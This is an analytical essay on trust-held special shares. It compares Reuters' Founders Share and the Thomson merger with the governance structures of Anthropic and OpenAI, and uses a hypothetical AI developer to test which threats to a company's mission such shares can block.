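Before the flotation, newspapers owned Reuters. The agency adopted its Trust Principles in 1941. Thomson Reuters' *Deed of Mutual Covenant* (2021) records that in 1953 the British, Australian and New Zealand press bodies that held all of Reuters' stock agreed to follow a set of principles as its owners.

The first of the five Trust Principles is that Reuters must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction". The second protects Reuters' integrity, independence and freedom from bias. The third and fourth require a reliable news service and due regard for customers outside the media. The fifth commits Reuters to developing its business to keep a leading position in the industry, an aim that can conflict with the first.

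Once the public could buy Reuters shares, a promise by the newspapers was no longer enough. The newspaper groups had A shares with four votes each, and the new Founders Share gave the trustees a separate safeguard. Reuters later planned to turn the A shares into ordinary one-vote shares, partly to make acquisitions and foreign listings easier. Tech Monitor reported that this would cut the newspaper groups' votes from 54% to 22% and leave the Founders Share to keep any single holder from dominating. By the end of 1997, Reuters' articles provided for only ordinary shares and the Founders Share.

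### Who the trustees are

Reuters Founders Share Company, which holds the Founders Share, is legally a company rather than a trust. It has no shareholders, and its only members are its own directors, known as trustees. Its *Memorandum of Association* makes upholding the Principles the company's purpose and forbids it to part with the share. A bidder therefore can't buy the share or the company that holds it.

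A nomination committee proposes new trustees, and the existing trustees decide whether to appoint them. According to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the committee includes the trustees' chair and deputy chair, three people the chair picks, one representative of Thomson Reuters' board, and representatives of British and Australian press associations. Two other members, historically judges of the European Court of Human Rights, are appointed in consultation with that court. Ordinary shareholders have no vote on these appointments.

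The 15 current trustees live in 11 countries and come from politics, diplomacy, the media, public service and business. They serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. In January 2026 they chose fellow trustee Stephen Toope, a former Cambridge vice-chancellor, as chair (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

The 1997 rules made the group very hard to capture from inside. If some trustees tried to remove a colleague, any other trustee who voted against the removal got one more vote than everyone in favour combined. The same rule covered changes to the Principles or the company's articles, so a single trustee could block a change that all the others supported.

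### What happens at 15% and 30%

The articles that Reuters adopted in December 1997 set two thresholds. The first barred anyone from having an interest in 15% or more of the shares. Unlike BAE's limit, it applied to British and foreign investors alike. It was also harsher, because an offender normally lost the votes on the whole holding, not just the excess. As at BAE, the directors had to demand a sale and carry it out themselves if the holder did not.

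Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a former Danish foreign minister, chaired the trustees in 2013. In *Principles and power*, an interview on The Baron, a website edited by a former Reuters journalist, he described an early test of the 15% ceiling. Rupert Murdoch, then a Reuters director, had built up a larger stake around the time of the flotation. The trustees told him to sell the excess or they would sell it for him, and he sold. Ellemann-Jensen heard this story from his predecessor, but it fits the British pattern of special shareholders getting their way through threats.

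If the trustees had reasonable grounds to believe that someone, alone or with others, controlled 30% of the votes or was trying to, they could serve a control notice on the company. While the notice was in force, the Founders Share carried enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution. The articles barred anyone from challenging the notice on the ground that the trustees had their facts wrong.

Whether or not there was a bidder, the Founders Share could defeat a resolution to wind up or reconstruct Reuters, to create shares with different voting rights, or to change a protected article. Two trustees could insist on using the share in these votes even if all the others disagreed, whereas a control notice needed a majority of the trustees at the meeting. A sale of the news business was not on the list of resolutions.

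### A hostile buyer with 40%

Suppose Merrow, the hypothetical ferry company, has the same articles, and a hostile buyer acquires 40 million of its 100 million shares. Merrow's board must serve a notice that suspends all 40 million votes. The buyer has to sell just over 25 million shares to get below 15%.

If the board is slow to act, perhaps because some directors like the buyer's plans, the trustees can serve a control notice themselves, since the buyer is well past 30%. At the next shareholder meeting, the buyer proposes three new directors. Holders of 70 million shares vote, with 42 million in favour (the buyer's 40 million and 2 million from allies) and 28 million against. The trustees cast just over 14 million votes against the resolution, and it fails.

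The trustees can also call a meeting to dismiss the directors who delayed. If the same shareholders cast 28 million votes for dismissal and 42 million against, just over 14 million votes from the Founders Share are again enough. A special resolution would need 126 million votes in favour to overcome 42 million against, so the Founders Share would carry 98 million votes, almost as many as all the ordinary shares combined.

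This is much more than a veto, because the trustees can choose the board. But they must withdraw the notice once they no longer think anyone has or is seeking control. In ordinary times, if Merrow's directors let the winter service deteriorate, the trustees can call a meeting, speak at it and send shareholders a statement of up to 5,000 words, but they can't vote on who runs the company.

### Why the trustees let Thomson in

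In May 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, agreed to buy Reuters for £8.7 billion. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, controlled Thomson. Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007) reported that the family would own 53% of the merged business, despite the 15% limit.

The trustees agreed to the merger. Their consent accompanied Thomson and Reuters' *Implementation Agreement* (2007), so they had decided by the day the two companies signed. Reuters' ordinary shareholders also backed the deal, with 99.84% of the shares voted at the court meeting in favour, according to Reuters.

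Ellemann-Jensen, who was a trustee at the time, said that Reuters no longer had the resources to keep its leading position, as the fifth Principle required. He recalled that the French Impressionist paintings he saw on the board's floor at his first meeting were gone by his second, and that Reuters had left the building by his third. The trustees also came to trust the Thomson family, which told them it already did business in line with the Principles. He told The Baron, "We could have said no," but he thought Reuters would then have continued "down the drain".

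In return, the Principles were to cover the whole merged group, not just the old Reuters. The trustees received a Founders Share in the new parent with the same rights. Woodbridge agreed to use its votes to support the Principles, and Thomson pledged to keep the independent process for choosing trustees.

The trustees made Woodbridge an "approved person", which exempts it from the 15% and 30% thresholds. Ellemann-Jensen said the trustees could step in if Woodbridge's stake fell below 35%. But Thomson Reuters' summary of the agreement describes the exemption as irrevocable for as long as the Thomson family controls Woodbridge, and mentions no minimum stake. Under either account, the trustees can't withdraw the exemption just because they dislike how the family runs the company.

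### A mission carried through a sale, or a barrier lifted

Unions representing Reuters staff thought the trustees had failed. An official of Britain's National Union of Journalists called the safeguards "worthless" and accused the trustees of being ready to "ride a coach and horses" through the Principles. The first Principle was the only one about who owned Reuters, and the trustees had let one family take a majority. When The Baron suggested the deal showed that the trustees could not stop a big transaction both sides wanted, Ellemann-Jensen conceded, "You've got a point there".

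The trustees' defence is that a special share exists to protect a purpose, and that independence would have been of little use to an agency that could not pay for its journalism. Without the share, Thomson could have bought Reuters with only the approval of its shareholders and a court. The trustees used their veto to ensure that the new company kept the Principles and had a share to protect them. Ministers bargained over Britoil in a similar way in 1988, although the concessions they obtained covered jobs and investment.

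The strength of this argument depends partly on how weak Reuters was. The vanished paintings are a sign of cost-cutting, but they don't prove that the agency could not have survived alone. Thomson was willing to pay £8.7 billion, which suggests that the business was still valuable, though much of that value probably lay in financial data rather than news. The trustees may also have been more united than a simple majority vote would require. If the 1997 rules still applied, two dissenters could probably have blocked the merger, because it involved changes to Reuters' articles.

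The critics are right about ownership, because the trustees gave up their barrier against the most important shareholder, probably for decades, and relied heavily on their opinion of one family. The trustees did preserve the formal protections for the news service in the sale. But the Principles don't rank independence above growth, so trustees facing an attractive bid can nearly always find a principle that supports accepting it. A founder who cares most about one aim should put it first in the charter, or require near-unanimity among the trustees to waive it.

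### The share's powers at Thomson Reuters today

Woodbridge and the Thomson family hold 70.56% of the common shares, according to an ownership filing published by Thomson Reuters. The remaining 29.44% falls short of the 30% threshold, so no outsider can reach it unless the family sells or the company issues new shares. An outsider could still exceed the 15% limit, but the family's majority already makes a hostile takeover impossible, so the trustees' power over votes would matter mainly if the family sold.

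The trustees' powers over the news business have become more useful. In January 2018 Thomson Reuters agreed to sell 55% of its financial data division to a group led by the private equity firm Blackstone. The Baron's *Trust Principles* (2018) reported that the trustees had agreed to two changes to the Principles if the sale went through. The first and third Principles now refer only to Reuters, the news business, instead of Thomson Reuters.

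For a decade, the old wording of the first Principle had required that Thomson Reuters never pass into the hands of any one interest, even though one family owned most of the company. The new wording is only a little less awkward, because the same family controls the company that owns Reuters.

The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013) reported that the trustees would intervene in a sale of the editorial business, but Ellemann-Jensen could offer only a "guess" that they would use the Founders Share to prevent it. The trustees must now consent in writing before Thomson Reuters transfers Reuters to an outsider or Reuters makes a material acquisition or disposal. Thomson Reuters must also give them a chance to comment before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief or president of Reuters.

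An agreement from December 2020 protects the newsroom from underfunding, which the Founders Share would not. The London Stock Exchange Group, which now owns the old financial data division, pays Reuters licence fees for news. Reuters must invest all of those fees in its own business, and it needs the trustees' consent to agree to any change that would harm the annual fee.

### The Economist and steward-owned companies

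The Economist's publisher is not listed, and its trustees hold trust shares with no ordinary votes or dividends. The trustees must approve the appointment of the editor and the chairman, and any transfer of the special shares that elect directors. This gives them a more direct say over the journalism than the Reuters trustees, who only have a right to be consulted about the editor.

Unlike Reuters, The Economist also capped votes, which kept a large shareholder from gaining control. When the education company Pearson sold its 50% stake in 2015, Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company, increased its own stake to 43.4%, but the articles limited any shareholder to 20% of the votes. The Reuters trustees might have asked for a similar cap on Woodbridge's votes, but Thomson was buying the whole company and would probably have refused.

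In steward-owned companies, the people who run the business usually hold nearly all the votes but can't take the profits or sell the company for their own gain. A foundation often holds a veto share with about 1% of the votes. The search engine Ecosia adopted this model in 2018, with the Purpose Foundation holding the veto share. The foundation can block a sale of the company or a change to the rules against selling it, but it doesn't choose the managers or set the strategy.

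China's special management shares are about the same size, but they are used to influence content rather than the sale of the company. A steward-owned company has fewer people pressing for a sale than a listed one, because the voting owners would not receive the proceeds. The foundation is therefore much less likely to face a multibillion-pound offer that nearly all the voting shareholders want to accept, as the Reuters trustees did.

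### How trustees differ from ministers

A minister with a special share may want to protect jobs, please voters or help another industry. The Reuters trustees have a much narrower purpose, because they must use their share to uphold the five Principles and no election depends on their decision. They can still disagree about how the Principles apply. In 2013 they were still debating whether Breakingviews, Reuters' commentary service, was compatible with freedom from bias.

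Trustees who approve their own successors can keep to a purpose for longer than a government, which may lose office and leave the share to a party with other plans. But outsiders cannot easily replace the trustees if their judgment is poor. The judges and press associations on the nomination committee reduce the risk that the trustees become a closed group, but the trustees still make the appointments.

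The trustees also don't answer to the public. MPs could question Nicholas Ridley the same day he gave up Jaguar's protection in 1989. Ellemann-Jensen told a meeting of former Reuters staff that the trustees were not a committee that receives and judges complaints, according to The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014). Their duty is only to ensure "to the extent possible" that the company follows the Principles, a qualification he had described to The Baron as a "cover my arse clause". EU law probably doesn't require private trustees to publish criteria for their vetoes either.

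The trustees and the British and Australian press associations that signed the deed binding Thomson Reuters to the Principles can enforce it, but readers and journalists can't. The associations must also consent to any amendment, so the trustees and the company can't weaken the deed on their own. This check is useful, but the associations can meet their own obligations by appointing people to the nomination committee, without spending anything on enforcement.

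The trustees' other weakness is that they have little money of their own. The deed provides for them to keep about £50,000 in the bank, whereas a minister has government lawyers. Thomson Reuters must pay their further costs on demand, including the cost of suing to enforce the Principles, so in a serious dispute the trustees would be asking their opponent to fund the case and might first have to sue for the money. They could refuse consent to a sale of Reuters without going to court, at least if the company respected the refusal. A complaint that the company was slowly undermining the newsroom's independence would be much harder to pursue, because the trustees would have to prove it.

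## The special shares that elect Anthropic's and OpenAI's boards

The Reuters trustees can block Thomson Reuters from selling its news business, but they do not normally choose its directors. By contrast, a trust at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, holds a single share that lets it elect a majority of the board but gives it no vote on a sale of the company.

A second special share gives Anthropic's seven founders most of the votes on other matters. In September 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve that arrangement. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq two months later, selling about $81 billion of ordinary shares at $83 each. The founders' share existed before the listing, so it did not breach Nasdaq's rules against taking votes from public shareholders.

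### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The filing sets out five classes of common stock. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, left their terms almost unchanged.

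| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F (one share) | Company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
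| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers nearly everything that shareholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest outside investors out of that vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Google and six other technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the IPO. Some of these companies also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, under contracts that give them rights their shares do not, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing.

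A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A bidder that bought Amazon's 14.6% stake could therefore vote those shares, although Amazon can't.

### Why new shares cannot dilute the founders

The Class F share does not have a fixed number of votes. Its votes always equal 50.1% of the total, so the number rises whenever Anthropic issues more Class A stock. If V is the number of Class A votes and F is the number of Class F votes, then:

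F = 0.501 × (F + V)

F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004 × V

The founders' share therefore has slightly more votes than all the Class A shares combined, however many there are.

Merrow, the hypothetical ferry company, has 100 million ordinary shares, so a share of this kind would carry about 100.4 million votes. If Merrow then issued 110 million new shares to one investor, that investor would own 52% of the ordinary shares but have only 26% of the total vote, because the special share's votes would rise to about 210.8 million. If the special share had kept its original 100.4 million votes, it would have fallen from 50.1% of the total vote to 32%.

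Low turnout strengthens the founders further, because the Class F share carries 50.1% of all eligible votes. If the owners of 60% of the Class A shares vote, it supplies almost 63% of the votes cast.

The founders also have Class A votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that the company's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares. The fund's shares made up roughly 5% of all Anthropic's shares, which implies a total of about 17 billion before the flotation and 18 billion after it. Roughly a third of all the shares are Class N. On those figures, the founders own about 14% of Class A, which adds around seven percentage points to their 50.1%. The shares sold in the flotation carry only 4% or 5% of the general vote.

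Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. That will reduce their Class A votes but not the power of the Class F share, which does not depend on how much stock they own.

### If the founders disagree or leave

The founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company and decide together how to vote it. If a majority of the remaining founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

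Suppose three founders favour a merger, three oppose it and the seventh will not take a side. If the Class A votes split 60–40 in favour, the Class F votes split in the same proportion, and the merger gets 60% of the total. The ordinary shareholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders deadlock, and the founders are a large group among those shareholders.

The Class F share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. If only three remained, any two of them could form a majority and decide the general vote. The share has no fixed expiry date and could last for decades.

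According to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will become staggered when the Class F share ends. Directors will be split into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms.

### The trust's four seats

The Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until 17 September 2026, when Anthropic consolidated them into one without reducing their power. Unlike the founders' share, the Class T share has no expiry date.

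Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally a majority of three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Since February 2026, it has had the right to elect four of seven.

Zinner reports that one of the four seats requires another party's approval as well as the trust's. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority. If the other party withheld approval, the fourth seat could stay empty.

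The trust has also been slow to use its rights. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, projected that the trust would be able to elect three of the five directors by November 2024, but by then it had chosen only one, Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent. It added Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025 and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April, bringing the trust's choices to four of the seven directors.

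Kreps resigned the next month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous study of the charter, noted on 7 October that the trust had still not replaced him. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three others: Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the company, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had the right to a majority throughout that summer, but its directors had held one for only a few weeks.

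Even with all four seats filled, the trustees advise Anthropic and choose directors but do not run the company. Popular AI points out that, according to the registration statement, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. The directors supervise the executives, who decide with their staff how to train and release Claude. The trustees can remove a director whose judgment they no longer trust, but they can't order a director to vote a particular way, because directors owe their duties to the company.

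### A hostile bid

Suppose a large technology company wants to buy Anthropic and the board refuses to negotiate. The bidder offers a high price directly to shareholders, and nearly all of them except the founders accept, including Amazon and Google.

The bidder now owns most of the company's economic value but has less than 49.9% of the votes. It can't elect any directors, because the founders' share decides the three general seats and the trust fills the other four. The bidder has spent more than a trillion dollars on a company it doesn't control, so a rational bidder would talk to the founders and the board before buying.

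The trust cannot stop shareholders from selling. The charter that loops examined entitled it only to advance notice before a majority of the shares changed hands. Its directors could respond, for example by adopting a poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level.

After the Class F share lapses, the same purchase would give the bidder control of the general vote. The Class N shares matter more then, because Amazon's and Google's stakes together make up 28% of the company and would carry at least 28% of the votes once the bidder bought them.

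The bidder would still have to wait for the seats it can contest to come up for election. If one of the three general seats fell into each group of directors, winning all three would take three annual meetings, or a little over two years, and would give the bidder three of the seven directors. As long as the trust kept its share and filled its seats, even an owner of every Class A share would not control the board.

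### An agreed merger

The trust is in its strongest position when the change of control is a merger, because the board must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. If all seven directors vote, approval takes four votes, so the four directors elected by the trust can together stop the proposal from reaching the shareholders.

If the board approves the merger, the shareholders vote next. The Class T share has no general vote, so the trust cannot object again at this stage. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the outstanding votes, so the founders can adopt or defeat the merger with it alone. While both special shares are in force, the founders can stop a merger, and so can the trust's directors if they vote together.

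That last condition is a limit because if one trust-elected director joined the three others, the board would approve the merger by four votes to three. The trustees could replace that director, but they would have to do it before the board approved the deal. Afterwards, the new board might face a claim for damages if it tried to withdraw from a signed agreement. Advance notice is therefore more useful to the trust than it looks, since it may give the trustees time to replace the director.

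Without the Class F share, ordinary shareholders would take over the second decision, but the trust's power over the first would not change. Mergers can also cancel special shares, as the *Warner* and *Avatex* cases showed, so when the trust's directors consider a merger, they are protecting the trust's own position as well as the company's purpose.

### A board contest

An activist investor who wants faster profits might try to replace some of Anthropic's directors without buying the company. Even if every public shareholder supported the activist's candidates, the Class F share could elect three others. The activist's only realistic chance to succeed is a deadlock among the founders, when the Class A votes decide the outcome.

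Once the Class F share is gone, the activist can win general seats with a majority of the votes cast, but only as each group comes up for election. The activist can never win the trust's seats this way, and would have to persuade the trustees to get a board majority.

| Event | With Class F in force | After Class F lapses | What the trust can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of most shares | Buyer has under half the general vote and wins no seats | Buyer can win up to three seats over several years | Receive notice; rely on its directors' defences |
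| Agreed merger | Needs the board and the founders | Needs the board and ordinary shareholders | Stop it if its four directors refuse |
| Contest for general seats | Founders decide unless deadlocked | Ordinary shareholders decide | Nothing directly; it keeps its own seats |
| Transfer of a very capable model | No general vote unless it amounts to selling the business | Same | Receive notice; rely on its directors to object |

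The table's last row covers a risk that has little to do with shares. An AI company could license or transfer a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, without selling the company, even though the weights may be its most valuable asset. The charter loops studied required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. If the decision comes to the board, the trust's directors can vote it down, but if executives treat it as ordinary business, the trustees have to persuade the directors to step in.

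### Who can override or end the trust

A share with no expiry date can still lose its power if the people with authority to change its rules agree to do so. For Anthropic's Class T share, those rules are in the company's charter, which creates the share, and the trust agreement, which governs the trust that owns it.

From the beginning, Anthropic's design let shareholders overrule the trustees in some circumstances. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* objected that the company had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If a small majority could abolish the trust, the trustees would always have to keep investors happy.

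The thresholds later became public and were high. In late 2025 overriding the trust took either 85% of the voting stock or three separate majorities:

- 75% of the founders' shares
- 50% of the Series A preferred stock, sold to early investors
- 75% of the other voting preferred stock

Amazon and Google held no voting stock, so neither counted towards these totals. According to the analysis of the earlier charter, changing its clauses on the trust also required the approval of three quarters of the directors. On a five-member board that meant four votes, so two directors elected by the trust could have blocked a change.

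By October 2026, however, loops had found no provision in Anthropic's pre-flotation charter that let shareholders override the trust. Shareholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several share classes. Loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. This account and the earlier one may describe the same majorities, which the charter requires for the conversion and the trust agreement requires for the override.

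The flotation changed who has a say in controlling Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the registration statement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' role probably explains the Class E shares, which the founders can't hold and which carry votes only on limited matters. Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections.

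On this reading, the founders can't overrule the trust on their own, even though they hold a majority of the general vote, and neither can public shareholders. A bidder who wanted to remove the trust would need the support of both Anthropic's founders and its employees, many of whom would become rich from their shares if the bid succeeded.

The 85% figure can't be assumed to apply to the listed company. The rule's alternative test counted classes of preferred stock, which companies normally convert into common stock when they list. The figure would also mean something different now that one share has 50.1% of the general vote. If the rule still required 85% of that vote, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or 70% of the Class A votes. Employees would have no special role, which doesn't fit Mowshowitz's account. His summary names the two groups that must agree but not the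 majority each needs, so the present threshold remains uncertain.

In June, before the founders had their special share, Fortune (2026) described an earlier version of the override as a power for a supermajority of investors. The word "investors" was fair for that version, whose test was based on voting stock, but it is misleading for the new structure, in which Amazon, Google and buyers of Class A stock seem to matter less than the staff.

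According to the registration statement, the Class T share could also end or pass to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. The company would keep its legal duty to balance profit with that purpose, but the trust would no longer choose the directors who carry out that duty.

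Someone must also be able to make the trustees follow their own rules. The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries who could sue. According to the terms quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough have the right to enforce the trust, but members of the public, whom it is meant to benefit, do not. At Reuters, outside press associations have that right.

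### How trustees are chosen

The trust has five positions. The existing trustees fill them by majority vote, after giving advance notice to the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Each term lasts one year, and trustees can renew it without limit. The registration statement describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so they should not gain from a higher share price.

One-year terms make it easy for trustees to replace one another. At Reuters in 1997, a single trustee could outvote all the others on removing a colleague. At Anthropic, if the trustees also decide renewals by majority vote, three of them could replace the other two within a year.

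Anthropic has some influence over who becomes a trustee. When the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, in January 2026, Anthropic said that the trustees select new members in consultation with the company. The nominating committee, which now receives advance notice of appointments, includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but according to KSL, Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls its board. The trustees can still appoint someone over the committee's objections.

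Anthropic announced five trustees in 2023, and only one of them remains:

| Trustee | Background | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023; chair |
| Jason Matheny | RAND, a policy research organisation | Left in December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | Left in April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a development charity | Founding trustee; left by early 2026 |
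| Zach Robinson | Centre for Effective Altruism | Founding trustee; left by early 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | Joined January 2026; gone by late October |
| Ben Bernanke | Former Federal Reserve chairman | Since June 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and national security adviser | Since October 2026 |

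Matheny left the trust to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. People who know enough about AI policy to be good trustees often hold or are offered jobs that conflict with the role.

The trust's expertise has shifted as a result. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the fields its trustees should cover, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in office when Anthropic went public were strong in the other three fields, but none had made a career in AI safety research as Christiano had. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The directors it chose also fit that description, since Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are known for running large organisations.

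### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit parent can appoint more of the company's directors than Anthropic's trust can at Anthropic. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received special rights to appoint every member of OpenAI Group's board and to remove any of them at any time.

The Foundation also received about 26% of the company's shares, then worth around $130 billion, and a warrant for more if OpenAI's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft had about 27%. When OpenAI issues new shares, the Foundation's percentage falls, but its right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

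Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in its share price, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's charitable spending depends heavily on OpenAI's. If someone offered a very high price for OpenAI, the Foundation would have to weigh its mission against tens of billions of dollars for its own programmes. However, the Foundation can afford lawyers and staff, which the Reuters trustees would have to ask their own company to pay for.

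The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met several conditions. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation keeps a safety and security committee that can require OpenAI to reduce the risks of its models, including by halting a release. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

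Anthropic's Class T share gives the trustees no equivalent to the power of the Foundation's committee, which can intervene in a particular release. The trustees have to work through directors, who supervise executives. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, but it belongs to the company, not the trust.

When OpenAI's new structure began, the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, except for Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, who served only on the Foundation's. The Foundation was therefore unlikely to use its right to dismiss the company's directors, since its own directors would be dismissing themselves. The Delaware conditions partly addressed this by requiring the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who are not on the company's board, including the committee's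 chair.

OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of the company before the restructuring, but it lost the one serious test of that control. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees had no vote, but they threatened to resign, and investors also applied pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a formal role in overruling the trust.

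The two structures differ in who must agree before the body that protects the company's mission can lose its power. At Anthropic, the founders and employees must agree. OpenAI would need the agreement of two elected attorneys general, at least to change the conditions they imposed. One critic quoted by Fortune expected that OpenAI might ask them to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure kept it from going public at a good price.

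## Which threats to an AI developer's mission a trust-held share can stop

Calder is a hypothetical AI developer, incorporated in Delaware and listed in New York. It has 1 billion ordinary shares trading at $200, seven directors, and one special share held by a trust with five trustees. Its charter commits it to testing every new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to withholding any model that fails. Unlike Anthropic's founders, Calder's founders have no special votes, so the trust's share must protect that commitment on its own.

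The trustees could hold either a veto share or a board share. A veto share would let them block any merger, any sale of substantially all the company's assets, and any purchase that takes one holder above 20% of the votes. A board share would let them elect and remove four of the seven directors but give them no veto.

| Threat | Veto share | Board share |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile purchase | Stops it above 20%, but misses a campaign to replace the board | Lets the buyer own the company but not choose most directors |
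| Agreed merger | Stops it | Stops it if all four directors refuse |
| Sale or exclusive licence of model weights | Stops a sale of nearly everything; may miss a licence | Stops it if the decision reaches the board and all four refuse |
| Hiring the staff and licensing the technology | Misses it | Can refuse the licence but cannot keep the staff |
| Pressure from cloud suppliers and lenders | Misses it | Delays it at best |
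| Gradual commercial drift | Misses it | Can reverse it if the trustees notice and object |
| Government pressure | Misses it, unless the government wants shares | Can support a refusal but cannot prevent retaliation |

### Buying the company

Suppose a rival offers $260 a share, or $260 billion in all, against the wishes of Calder's board. If the trustees have a veto share and refuse consent, the rival can't vote more than 20% of the shares. But it could still ask the other shareholders to elect its candidates as directors. If holders of 80% of the shares vote, the candidates need just over 40% to win, so the rival only has to win over holders of another 20% or so. The new board could then end the safety tests without any transaction that needs the trust's consent.

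A drafter could close this gap by defining a change of control to include the election of a rival's candidates to most board seats. The trustees could then overturn the shareholders' choice of directors, a power nearly as strong as the one the board share gives them.

If the trust held a board share, the rival could buy every ordinary share and still elect only three directors. It would receive all of Calder's profits but could not run the company.

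In an agreed merger, the two kinds of share differ mainly in who has to refuse. Trustees with a veto share can block the deal themselves, while trustees with a board share depend on all four of their directors to refuse it. If Calder were a public benefit corporation, the law would probably let the directors turn down the $60 billion premium. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that the duty to balance profit with other aims barely limits how far such directors can favour the mission. But directors may not use their legal power to refuse, just as the Reuters trustees did not use theirs when Thomson took over the company.

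### Taking the model without the company

A buyer who wants Calder's technology may not need its shares. Suppose a cloud company offers $30 billion for the exclusive right to run and modify Calder's best model for ten years. Calder would keep its staff, brand and older models, so its managers could argue that it had not sold substantially all its assets, or even that it had sold nothing, and they might well win. The cloud company could then release a modified version of the model that Calder had never tested.

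Going to court after a model's weights have been transferred would be of little use. A judge can order a buyer to return a ship, but nobody can be sure that a buyer has deleted every copy of the weights or that its engineers have forgotten what they learned from them. The trustees therefore need to be able to refuse the transfer before it happens.

Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI's Foundation can veto certain major transactions and sales of material assets, whereas the Anthropic charter they studied, which predates the flotation, gave the trust only five days' notice of some major transactions. In that time the trustees would have to meet, understand the deal, and persuade or replace directors. They might manage this if they already had a lawyer on call and a candidate in mind.

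### When the staff can leave

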